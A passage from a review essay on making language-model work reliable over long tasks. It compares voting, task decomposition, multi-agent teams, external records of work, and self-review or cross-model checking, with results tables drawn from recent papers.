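| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
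| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Qwen3-235B | 14 | 0 | 100 | 84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 15 | 0 | 94 | 96 |
| Qwen3-235B | 16 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

LEAD made the largest difference where voting failed completely. It did worse than voting for Qwen3 at n = 14, although the paper describes its advantage as consistent. Looking ahead can reduce accuracy because writing eight moves is harder than writing one. For o4-mini, it improved accuracy on the hardest steps but slightly lowered average accuracy per step. At n = 13, LEAD used 7 million tokens per solution with o4-mini, compared with 1.5 million for voting.

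LEAD can also fail, because it accepts a wrong answer without looking ahead if the first votes all agree on it. If a step gives the same wrong answer in 90% of calls, 17 first votes would all agree on it about 17% of the time. Pushkin and Abbé work around this by collecting 70 first votes, which would reduce that chance to less than 0.1%. The extra votes would explain why LEAD's token use for GPT-5.2 rose from 8.9 million per solution at n = 16 to 43.5 million at n = 17.

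These extra votes are meant to reveal doubt, since a single dissenting answer makes the software look ahead. At an error rate of 99%, however, even 70 votes would all be wrong about half the time. If the model makes the same mistake in every call, no number of votes will reveal it.

A program that counts checkers could catch the mistakes described here with less computation. It could reject any board without n checkers of each colour, much as MAKER's software rejected replies that did not list every disk exactly once. Pushkin and Abbé left that filter out of their voting method and consider it unclear whether it would catch consistent errors, but it would catch a missing or extra checker. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against relying on voting alone than against MAKER as a whole.

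### Questions, stories and code

Puzzles with a known strategy don't require deciding how to split the task. *Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini on ordinary benchmarks using six methods, five of which are shown in the table. The second column is an answer without written reasoning, and the third is step-by-step reasoning in one reply. The other three methods use separate calls to the model. In the first, the model decides each step after seeing the result of the last one. In the other two, it plans all the steps in advance, either as a fixed sequence or as a network in which some parts don't depend on others.

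| Task (score in %) | Direct answer | Reasoning in one reply | One step at a time | Planned sequence | Planned network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 32.8 | 93.5 | 91.6 | 92.5 | 90.8 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 17.1 | 50.1 | 44.7 | 52.1 | 48.0 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 83.6 | 86.2 | 89.9 | 82.5 | 84.3 |
| Story with 5 trivia answers | 46.5 | 49.6 | 61.5 | 62.5 | 64.3 |
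| Story with 10 trivia answers | 51.4 | 51.3 | 62.7 | 54.3 | 63.9 |
| Questions combining several facts (HotpotQA) | 60.3 | 63.2 | 53.3 | 63.0 | 65.2 |

In mathematics, nearly all the improvement came from having the model reason at all, and splitting the work into separate calls added little or nothing. Separate calls helped most with the stories, where the model can look up each trivia answer independently. On HotpotQA, deciding one step at a time scored ten points lower than reasoning in one reply.

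The planned network used about four times as many tokens as the single-reply methods. Liu and colleagues also varied the size of the models that planned and carried out the steps in MATH problems, and found that a larger model helped more with carrying out the steps than with planning them. MAKER's developers suggest using weaker models for most calls, but this result supports that only when the steps are easy.

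GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and the benefit of splitting seems to shrink as models improve. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,433 questions that combine several facts. One asks which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. It splits into three questions: which countries were the founders, what their capitals are, and which capital is furthest north. The researchers checked every split by hand, so any errors came from the models' answers and not from how the question was split. The models had no access to outside information.

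Each model answered the original question directly, all the sub-questions in one call, and each sub-question in a separate call without the original question. The figures below are averages over the six question sets, calculated from the published results.

| Model | Direct accuracy | Change, one call for all sub-questions | Change, separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 32.1% | +11.0 points | +12.1 points |
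| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.2% | +11.5 points | +11.4 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.9% | −3.0 points | −3.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | +0.6 points | −3.1 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.6% | +0.3 points | −3.7 points |

Madhwal and colleagues suggest that the strongest models already work through the intermediate steps on their own. GPT-5.1 had reasoning switched on, so it reasoned even before giving direct answers. Separate calls also make early errors harder to catch. If a model names the wrong country in the first call, the software inserts that country into the next question, and the later calls don't include the original question to check it against. This is the no-recovery bottleneck again, though Madhwal and colleagues did not test whether it caused the losses.

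Splitting a task cannot give a model a fact it lacks, but it can reveal that the fact is missing. A model usually repeats facts it knows, while the answers it invents tend to vary. Madhwal and colleagues therefore had each model answer "I don't know" whenever its direct answer disagreed with the one it reached by splitting the task. This method detected errors better than standard measures of uncertainty did.

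In some results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, more than 50 times as many correct direct answers came from cases where the two methods agreed as from cases where they disagreed. Rejecting answers when the methods disagree would therefore discard few correct ones. But the ratio does not measure what fraction of the agreed answers were correct. If a model has learned a false fact, both methods can produce the same wrong answer, so checking for disagreement mostly detects variance and can miss bias.

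### Choosing where to cut

Most methods leave the choice of subtasks to a person or a model. *An Approach for Systematic Decomposition of Complex LLM Tasks* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ACONIC, a method that derives the subtasks from the structure of the task, described as variables with constraints between them. Suppose Alice must meet Bob and Charlie separately. Bob is free only in the afternoon, while Alice and Charlie are also free in the morning. Both meetings depend on Alice's timetable, even though they look like separate subtasks. If one model call schedules Alice and Charlie for the afternoon without considering Bob, the other call can't find a time for Alice and Bob.

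ACONIC draws a graph with a point for every variable and a line between any two variables that appear in the same constraint. It then covers the graph with overlapping groups, called bags, arranged in a tree. Every constraint must fit inside at least one bag, and the bags that share a variable must be connected. If each bag has a valid solution and the solutions agree on the shared variables, together they solve the whole task. A graph's treewidth measures how well it can be split:

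treewidth = size of the largest bag − 1, for the division that makes this bag as small as possible

A chain in which each variable affects only the next has a treewidth of 1, so you can split it into groups of two variables. If each of 20 variables constrains all the others, the treewidth is 19, and you have to consider all 20 together.

On SAT-Bench, a set of logic puzzles told as stories, models assigned values step by step and the software reported any violated constraint. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49.3% of the puzzles when shown all the constraints and 58.1% when shown only those in the relevant bag. Llama 3 70B improved from 21.5% to 36.5% with the same change. On Spider, a test of turning questions into database queries, ACONIC scored 56.1%, while a method in which the model explores several lines of reasoning scored 50.7%.

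These gains suggest that where a task is split matters, but the method needs a complete list of constraints. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that, given that list, an ordinary constraint solver can solve the SAT-Bench puzzles directly. They add that many practical tasks are too ambiguous to describe completely as constraints.

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* proves that any computable problem can be split recursively into subtasks that each need exponentially less context than solving the whole problem in one sequence would. The proof does not cover how often a model gets a subtask wrong, so hard steps remain a problem.

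### Dividing work among several agents

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a team of agents does better than one agent with the same tools, instructions and computing budget. They tried 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared four kinds of team. In independent teams, agents worked alone, and the software joined their results without comparing them. In centralised teams, a coordinating agent assigned work to three others and combined their findings. In decentralised teams, agents debated with one another. Hybrid teams had both a coordinator and some direct exchange between agents.

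| Benchmark (average success) | One agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office tasks (WorkBench) | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Crafting in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 57% | 17% | 28% |

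A team suited financial analysis, because one agent could read regulatory news while others studied company filings and business operations, but it did not suit crafting. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the wall in three turns. A centralised team assigned the recipe lookup, the inventory check and the crafting to different agents, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

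The losses on PlanCraft come from both the way the teams divided the task and the fixed total budget. Messages between agents leave fewer tokens for the work itself, and each agent gets fewer turns. A team with a larger budget might lose less, but it would cost more to run.

The paper reports an "error amplification" factor of 1 for a single agent, 4.4 for centralised teams and 17.2 for independent teams. The researchers estimate this factor from the tokens in the agents' records, as a measure of the extra work caused by failures of coordination, so it does not mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often.

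Failure rates differ much less. Single agents failed 53.4% of tasks on average, while independent teams failed 63.0% and centralised teams 53.7%, or 1.18 and 1.01 times the single-agent rate. A ratio of 17 would be impossible, because a team that always failed would fail 1.9 times as often as a single agent. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives a similar limit from theory. If agents work on separate subtasks with independent errors, and one error spoils the result, n agents fail at most n times as often as one. For the independent teams here, which had three agents, that limit would be three times.

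The data suggest that some contact between agents helps. Teams with a coordinator or debate made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents, while independent teams made 4.6% more. But the amplification factor by itself had no significant effect on success once the analysis accounted for other features of the teams. Each team structure also had the same amplification factor on every benchmark, so the analysis can't easily separate the factor's effect from that of the structure's other features.

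Kim, Gu and colleagues also conclude that additional agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of a benchmark's tasks. They call this their most robust result. It fits the table, but its statistical support is weaker than "most robust" suggests. The term that tests whether a high single-agent score reduces the benefit of more agents has a p-value of 0.004 in the simple analysis, but 0.105 when the analysis allows for the results coming from only six benchmarks. The main term that remains significant is the single-agent score itself, which shows that agents do better on easier tasks.

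Their formula chose the best structure for 87% of the combinations they had not used to fit it. For three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, it predicted that a hybrid team would do best, but a centralised or decentralised team did better each time. How separable the work is seems a safer guide to whether splitting will help than a universal threshold.

### When a split helps

Splitting a task is most likely to help when the choices made in one part do not restrict the choices in another. Reading several kinds of company records meets this condition, but scheduling two meetings for the same person does not, because the meetings cannot overlap. One call should handle choices that constrain each other, even if that makes the call longer.

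The information passed from one call to the next also has to be compact, and the model has to write it reliably. Models miscopied even a row of 27 cells. Before splitting a task, a developer can test how often the model writes this information correctly, separately from how often it chooses the right action.

Finally, the task should have no step that the model consistently gets wrong. Random testing can miss such steps. If a million-step task contains ten hard steps, a random sample of 10,000 steps has only about a 10% chance of including one. A better test would run the model many times on each of the unusual states, such as those with the longest rows of identical checkers. If the same wrong answer keeps winning the vote, more votes will only confirm the mistake, so the step needs more context, a different model or an ordinary program.

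## Does keeping the state of the work outside the model's context help?

A record of the work kept outside the model's context helps most when it contains everything the next step needs and replaces the earlier conversation. When agents wrote notes but also kept the full history, none of ten models did better on long tasks than without notes. Most experiments compare average scores, so they show little about whether such a record makes repeated runs agree more often.

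### A running total in a variable

In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, the model has to find its last total in a growing conversation. A program could instead keep the total in a variable and give each call the dictionary, the current total and the next word. If the total is 40 and the word's number is −45, the model returns −5, which the program stores for the next call. The five-hundredth call is as short as the first and contains no earlier mistakes, so the model cannot condition on them. MAKER passed the positions of the disks from call to call in the same way.

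Keeping the running total in a variable does not protect it from a wrong entry. If the model returns 5 instead of −5, every later total will be 10 too high, even if the later additions are right. The program can reduce this risk by asking the model only for the word's number and doing the addition itself. It can also save each number so a later check can find the wrong one.

Sinha and colleagues tested a similar idea by giving Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns. The model stayed accurate for longer when they kept fewer turns. The latest reply always contained the current total, so the model lost nothing it needed. But keeping fewer turns both shortens the context and removes old mistakes, so this test does not show which change helped more.

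A fixed window would fail on a task where step 90 depends on a fact from step 3. Trimming can also change how a model reasons. When Sinha and colleagues removed the written reasoning from earlier turns, the model stopped reasoning step by step, perhaps because it was imitating the replies that remained.

### Four kinds of record

Few tasks have a state as simple as one number. The table shows four common ways of recording more complicated work.

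| Record | How it works | Error it can remove | Error it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | A model condenses the history, and the agent continues from the summary. | A misleading earlier mistake, if the summary omits it | A lost detail, or a wrong conclusion separated from the evidence against it |
| Agent's own notes | The agent chooses what to write in a file or notepad and reads it later. | A fact buried in a long history | A false note that later steps trust |
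| Structured record | A program stores values in variables or named fields. | A forgotten or miscopied value | A wrong value carried forward exactly, or a lost fact that has no field |
| Retrieved memory | Software searches records of past work and adds the closest matches to the context. | A missing fact or method | An outdated, irrelevant or false record |

These forms can overlap. *ACM* (2026) describes two systems for agents that search the web. In ReSum, a separate model condenses the history into a paragraph when the context nears a set limit. In AgentFold, the agent replaces part of its history with a record of what it explored, what it concluded and what remains open. Listing the open questions may keep the agent from later treating a guess as settled.

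A summary can change an agent's next action even when no essential fact is missing. *FoldAct* (2025) addresses this by training the model to give similar probabilities to its possible actions whether it is given the summary or the full history. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025) keeps only the important results of completed side tasks. It reports that agents using this method matched or beat agents with larger context windows on coding and research tasks, and that the method was more stable than summarising.

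### Repeating the facts or starting again

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that an old conversation can itself harm a model's performance. The researchers split 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then supplies the numbers in later turns.

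Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores fell by an average of 39% when the instructions came in pieces over several messages. When the models received all the pieces in one message, they scored about 95% as well as they did originally, so rewording the instructions explains little of the loss. The models often answered before they had all the facts, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on those answers.

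Laban and colleagues also tested whether repeating the facts would help. The table gives average scores on four of the tasks.

| How the model received the facts | Earlier conversation in context | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| One piece per turn | Yes | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated each time | Yes | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, with all pieces repeated at the end | Yes | 66.5 | 76.6 |
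| All pieces in one message | No | 84.4 | 90.9 |

In the last two rows, the final message to the model contains the same facts. For GPT-4o, repeating them at the end recovered 17.5 points, and presenting them without the old conversation added 14.3 more. For GPT-4o-mini, the gains were 16.1 and 17.9 points. Scattering the facts and keeping the old conversation therefore seem to lower scores by about the same amount.

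The scoring probably understates how much the multi-turn format hurt performance. A correct answer at any turn counted as a success, so models in that format could make several attempts, and the repetition at the end gave them one more. Models that received all the facts in one message had only one attempt.

Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then paste the result into a new conversation. Their experiment supports restarting with a correct list of facts. But the researchers prepared and checked those facts themselves, and a model that has been making errors may include its own assumptions in the list.

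Newer models still have this problem, though perhaps to a lesser degree. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), all five models did worse when the instructions came in pieces, and the size of the loss varied with the model and the task. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) presented the answer options to medical questions one after another instead of all at once. This lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, compared with 16.8 for GPT-4o. That test is too different from giving instructions in pieces to show that GPT-5.2 would also handle those well.

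Models can also stop meeting earlier requirements as they revise their work. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models on 542 programming tasks whose requirements changed over eight turns. Depending on the model, in 40% to 73% of tasks it broke behaviour that had been correct, and it rarely restored that behaviour in later turns. Keeping a list of requirements in a file is meant to prevent this, but it only works if the agent consults the list.

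### Notes added to the full history

Khanal and colleagues tested note-taking on their benchmark of 396 agent tasks. The agent could save a note at any time, and the software included all saved notes in the instructions on every later turn. The conversation history also stayed in the context, so they tested adding notes to the history, not replacing it with notes.

The table shows partial credit on tasks that would take a person more than 30 minutes. The published changes were calculated from unrounded scores, so some differ slightly from what you get by subtracting the scores in the other columns.

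| Model | Without notes | With notes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.85 | 0.71 | −0.14 |
| Mistral 24B | 0.71 | 0.58 | −0.13 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.36 | 0.28 | −0.08 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.26 | 0.20 | −0.06 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.90 | 0.87 | −0.03 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 0.76 | 0.73 | −0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.58 | 0.55 | −0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.09 | 0.07 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.59 | 0.59 | −0.01 |
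| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.00 |

The average fell from 0.60 to 0.55. Khanal and colleagues conclude that memory aids "universally hurt" agents on long tasks, although they classify four of the ten results as neutral. They also classify a change of −0.03 inconsistently, as neutral for DeepSeek but harmful for GLM and Llama 3.3.

The direction of the results is more convincing than the size of the effect for any one model. In a trial with 19 tasks, notes raised Mistral Nemo's score on long tasks by 0.05 and lowered Llama 3.3 70B's by 0.13. In the full study, notes lowered Mistral Nemo's score by 0.06 and Llama's by 0.03. Khanal and colleagues give no uncertainty ranges for these changes.

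They attribute the losses to the overhead of keeping notes, since writing them takes steps and rereading them takes up context. The benchmark's limit of 120,000 input tokens per run may have made this overhead more harmful, because the software resent all the notes on every turn. Some of the losses may therefore have come from agents running out of tokens rather than from notes misleading them.

When an agent seems to have lost track of the task, Khanal and colleagues recommend saving the state, clearing the context and continuing from the last verified checkpoint. They list this as future work and have not tested it.

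They also estimate that splitting long tasks into short segments, with a restart between them, could raise DeepSeek V3's success rate from 79.8% to 92.9%. But 92.9% is its success rate on a single short task. If a long task consists of four such segments and all of them must succeed, the rate would be 0.929⁴, or about 74%, which is lower than the 79.8% without splitting. Restarting would produce the predicted gain only if it made each segment more reliable or let the agent retry failed ones.

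### Moving the input into a file or variable

Much of a long context is often material the agent has to read rather than a record of its own work. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) compared coding agents that received this material in the prompt with the same agents reading it from a file. The table gives the scores for both setups.

| Agent and model | Questions about code | Web research | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
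|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode with GPT-5 | 18 → 64 | 0 → 94 | 32 → 52 | 3.1 → 4.8 |
| OpenCode with Qwen3-Coder | 12 → 40 | 0 → 58 | 36 → 24 | 0 → 2.1 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.1 | 12 → 62 | 0 → 84 | 40 → 48 | 0.1 → 6.5 |

The gains on research tasks mainly show that an agent can search a file too large for its context. The inputs for those tasks contained 6 to 11 million tokens, and some inputs for the code questions were also too large to fit in context.

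OOLONG is a better test of whether a file reduces errors on input that the model could otherwise read directly. Its inputs have about 131,000 tokens, and the agent has to classify nearly every entry and combine the results. Moving the inputs into a file helped two of the agents and hurt the third. The test had only 50 tasks, so a change of 8 points is four tasks, and the smaller differences could easily be chance.

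A recursive language model keeps more of the work outside the model's context than a coding agent with a file does. The software stores the input as a variable in a Python session and gives the model only the input's length, its first few words and instructions for accessing it. The model writes code that reads parts of the input, saves intermediate results in other variables, and can call a language model on selected pieces. Only a short extract of what the code prints enters the main model's context.

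On OOLONG-Pairs, where the task is to compare nearly all pairs of entries, GPT-5 scored 0.1 when it read the input directly and 43.9 when it could use code and variables. Its score rose to 58.0 when the code could also call GPT-5-mini, and to 76.0 with three levels of calls. Putting the input into a file had barely helped the coding agents on its own, so the gain seems to come from having a program organise the work.

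Zhang and colleagues also compared this method with an agent that summarised its context whenever it filled up. On web research, GPT-5 scored 70.5 with summaries and 91.3 as a recursive model with one level of calls. For Qwen3-Coder, the scores were 38.0 and 44.7. The GPT-5 comparison somewhat favours the recursive model, because the much smaller GPT-5-nano wrote the summaries.

More calls can also spread mistakes. On questions about code, Qwen3-Coder scored 66 with variables alone, 56 with one level of calls and 44 with three levels. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to the model's frequent programming errors, which affected the further calls.

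The method's value on reasoning problems depended on the subject. GPT-5.2 was tested on problems made of connected parts, first directly, then as a recursive model, and then with hints about how to divide each problem.

| Subject (score in %) | Direct | Recursive model | Recursive model with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
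| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |

Without hints, the method greatly improved results in chess and logic but made them much worse in mathematics and computer science. With hints, GPT-5.2 scored higher in every subject than it did when answering directly. Storing intermediate results outside the context therefore did not remove the need to divide the problem well.

### Do repeated runs agree more?

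Zhang and colleagues report how much the cost of their runs varied, but not how much the scores varied between repeated runs. Khanal and colleagues ran every task three times with notes and three times without, but they compare the two by average partial credit.

Laban and colleagues measured variation by running each instruction ten times. They define aptitude as the 90th percentile of the scores and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. When the instructions came in pieces, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%.

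Laban and colleagues' additional experiment on temperature comes closest to testing whether a complete record makes results more repeatable. At the normal temperature, GPT-4o's unreliability was 41.0 when it received the facts over several turns and 20.2 when it received them in one message; GPT-4o-mini's was 49.8 and 20.2. Reducing the temperature to 0 lowered the single-message values to 5.8 and 9.5, but unreliability in the conversations stayed at about 30 even when the simulated user's temperature was also 0. Laban and colleagues attribute this remaining unreliability to small early differences between runs.

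Unreliability is a cruder measure than error-incoherence. On a task scored only as right or wrong, a model that succeeds in eight of ten runs and one that succeeds in two both have an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100, but their error-incoherence would be 0.8 and 0.2. If a model's successes fall from ten in ten runs to six, aptitude stays at 100 and the whole loss appears as unreliability. So the finding that models mostly keep their ability but lose reliability is less informative than it sounds.

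Retrieval can make results less repeatable. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) applied the same two measures to systems that answer questions over several turns. Without retrieved documents, splitting the question lowered aptitude but left unreliability unchanged. With retrieval, aptitude held up, but unreliability rose, by 5.1 to 7.8 points for the ten models in one comparison. These systems retrieved documents rather than records of past work, but a memory of past work could have the same effect if some runs retrieve the right record and others do not.

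A false record can increase either the variance or the bias of the errors. If each run writes its own notes and makes different mistakes in them, the results vary more. If all the runs read the same false entry from a shared memory, they are likely to fail in the same way, which increases bias.

None of these studies measured error-incoherence with and without an outside record. Khanal and colleagues have released their run logs, which would allow a rough first estimate from the three attempts at each task. A better test would run the same long tasks many times with either a full history, a summary or a record kept by a program, give each method the same token budget, and report bias and variance separately.

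## Do independent checks catch the errors that remain?

Unlike voting, a check can catch a mistake that a model makes in every run, as long as the checker does not make the same mistake. Models miss most of their own errors, and experiments do not clearly show that reviewing the work in a fresh conversation helps. A different model catches some errors that the first model misses. Automated tests depend least on a model's judgement, but each test checks only the behaviour it exercises.

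### How much a check removes

Suppose 10% of a model's results are wrong, and a checker rejects 80% of the wrong results and 5% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 results, the checker accepts 20 of the 100 wrong ones and 855 of the 900 right ones. Of the 875 accepted results, 2.3% are wrong. With e for the share of results that are wrong, c for the share of wrong results the checker catches, and f for the share of right results it rejects (its false alarms),

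share of accepted results that are wrong = e(1 − c) / (e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f))

Now suppose the checker always misses half of the model's errors because it would make the same errors. It still catches 80% of the other half, so it accepts 60 wrong results, and 6.6% of the results it accepts are wrong. A second checker helps only if it has different blind spots. In the table, the software accepts a result only if every checker does.

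| Checkers | Accepted results that are wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| One, sharing no errors with the model | 2.3% |
| Two, sharing no errors with the model or each other | 0.5% |
| One, blind to half of the model's errors | 6.6% |
| Two, both blind to the same half | 6.0% |

A check is independent if it catches the model's own errors as often as it catches errors from elsewhere. The half-blind checker is not independent, since it would catch 80% of errors unrelated to the model's habits but only 40% of those the model makes. Researchers often plant errors in experiments so that they know where the errors are, and a checker may do better on these than on the errors it will meet in use.

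A partly blind checker also raises more false alarms for each error it catches. The independent checker rejects 45 right results and 80 wrong ones. The half-blind checker rejects the same number of right results but only 40 wrong ones, so more than half of its rejections are false alarms.

### A model reviewing its own answer

The least independent check is to ask a model to review the answer it has just given. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer, and then answer again. In a second version, they used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right.

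| Accuracy (%) | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Stopped by the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Unaided review lowered accuracy in all four cases. The last column shows that the models could repair some wrong answers, but they could not tell which answers needed repair. (The common-sense questions are multiple-choice, so part of the gain there comes simply from learning that one option is wrong and trying another.)

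Review is especially risky when a model is already accurate. GPT-4 answered 955 of every 1,000 mathematics questions correctly before review. If review makes 2% of those answers wrong, it adds 19 errors, so it must correct 19 of the 45 original errors (42%) to keep accuracy from falling.

These models are now old, and later work suggests that whether a model corrects a mistake depends partly on whose mistake it appears to be. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested 14 openly available models, none of which had training in long reasoning. The test placed the same wrong statement, such as "The answer is 3" for 1 + 1, in the model's own reply in one version and in the user's message in the other.

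Tsui's "blind spot" is the proportion by which a model's accuracy falls when the error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. The average was 64.5%. At that average, a model that recovers from 80 of 100 errors in the user's message would recover from only 28 if they were in its own reply. The blind spot was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger commercial model.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%, which shows that the models often had the knowledge to correct themselves. Tsui traces the failure to training data. In common collections of example conversations, the typical reply contains no correction words such as "wait" or "however". In two collections of text from reasoning models, the typical reply contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

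Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about self-correction. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, they altered steps in the written reasoning of several openly available models and found that the models often corrected the errors, even without training in long reasoning. The two results are compatible, because a model can correct many errors in its own text and still correct fewer than it would in someone else's.

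Both experiments mostly used errors that the model had not made itself. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the models as the user's. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so changing the apparent source of a mistake recovers only a small part of what a model misses. If a checker caught 10% of errors and wrongly flagged 5% of correct results, the share of wrong results in the earlier example would fall only from 10% to 9.5%. A reviewer might do somewhat better, since it only has to flag an error, whereas Tsui counted a success only when the model reached the right answer.

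### The same model in a fresh conversation

A reviewer in a fresh conversation cannot see the earlier reasoning, so it cannot simply follow that reasoning to the same conclusion. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested whether this helps. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work in Korean, consisting of code, technical tutorials and scripts for talks. One error of each of five types was added to every piece, and the same model then reviewed the work under four conditions. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) later gave the same pieces to models from OpenAI and Google.

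| Reviewer | What it received | Planted errors caught | Findings that matched no planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, same conversation | Everything | 28% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, second review in the same conversation | Everything, including the first review | 23% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fresh conversation | Request and work | 22% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fresh conversation | Work only | 27% | 69% |
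| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Work only | 24% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Work only | 29% | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 | Work only | 40% | 73% |

The last column overstates the false alarms because any finding that did not match a planted error counted as false, even if it was a real error Claude made while writing the piece. The column also can't be used as f in the formula, because it gives a share of findings, while f is the share of correct results that are rejected.

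The first version of *Cross-Context Review* reported that reviewing work in a fresh conversation was clearly better than an ordinary review in the conversation that produced it. Song has since withdrawn that claim because the advantage came from the first of three rounds. Song also excluded one round of same-conversation reviews because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so they may not have been the model's output.

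A review in a fresh conversation still did better than a second review in the old one. But this comparison is flawed because the fresh reviews were in English and the others in Korean, and the software that matched findings to errors compared the findings with Korean text. Starting a new conversation for a second review has little downside, but the evidence that this beats a single ordinary review is weak.

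The reviews were also inconsistent. Across the three rounds, the fresh reviewer that saw only the work caught 56, 37 and 29 of the 150 errors. Checking therefore varies between runs, as the original work does. Combining several reviews catches errors that one of them missed, and two such reviews together caught between 45 and 64, depending on the rounds combined.

### A different model

One fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together caught 85 of the 150 errors, while two fresh reviews by Claude caught 64. The 95% interval for the gain is 7 to 22 percentage points. But GPT-5.4 also caught more errors than Claude on its own. On the 29 pieces that allowed the comparison, the mixed pair caught 82 of 145 errors and two reviews by GPT-5.4 caught 76, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The benefit may therefore come from using a better reviewer rather than from mixing models.

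The two models found partly different errors. Two reviews by the same model shared 52% to 62% of their findings, while reviews by Claude and another model shared 37% to 46%. But the models' catches were still not independent. In the first round, Claude caught 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 caught 64. If every error had been equally likely to be caught, and one model's catches had been unrelated to the other's, about 24 errors would have been caught by both (56 × 64 / 150). The actual overlap was 35, and both models missed 65 errors.

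Checkers can make the same mistakes even when they don't copy each other. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and a vote among the versions hides individual faults. The technique relies on the teams making different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in a paper published in 1986. Programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions from one specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million inputs. The individual programs rarely failed, but several failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their faults were independent. Some inputs were harder to handle, and programmers working separately made mistakes on them.

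Separate authorship is thus weak evidence that people's errors are independent. It is probably even weaker evidence for language models, because their makers train them on much of the same text. The multiple-choice results on voting support this, since accurate models from different companies often give the same wrong answers.

A different model can also introduce errors of its own. Song sorted the other models' 1,995 unmatched findings by keyword and attributed 187 to gaps in the reviewers' knowledge. In 136 of those, the reviewer objected that a real tool or feature did not exist. Results also varied with the kind of work. On tutorials, every review by another model scored higher than every review by Claude, while on code a fresh review by Claude scored highest. Each comparison covered only ten pieces, and Song did not test the differences for significance.

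### Agents that skip the check or ignore its result

In practice, many agents fail without any adequate check. Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied such failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they annotated more than 1,600 records from seven multi-agent systems and identified 14 types of failure in three groups: system design, coordination between agents, and verification.

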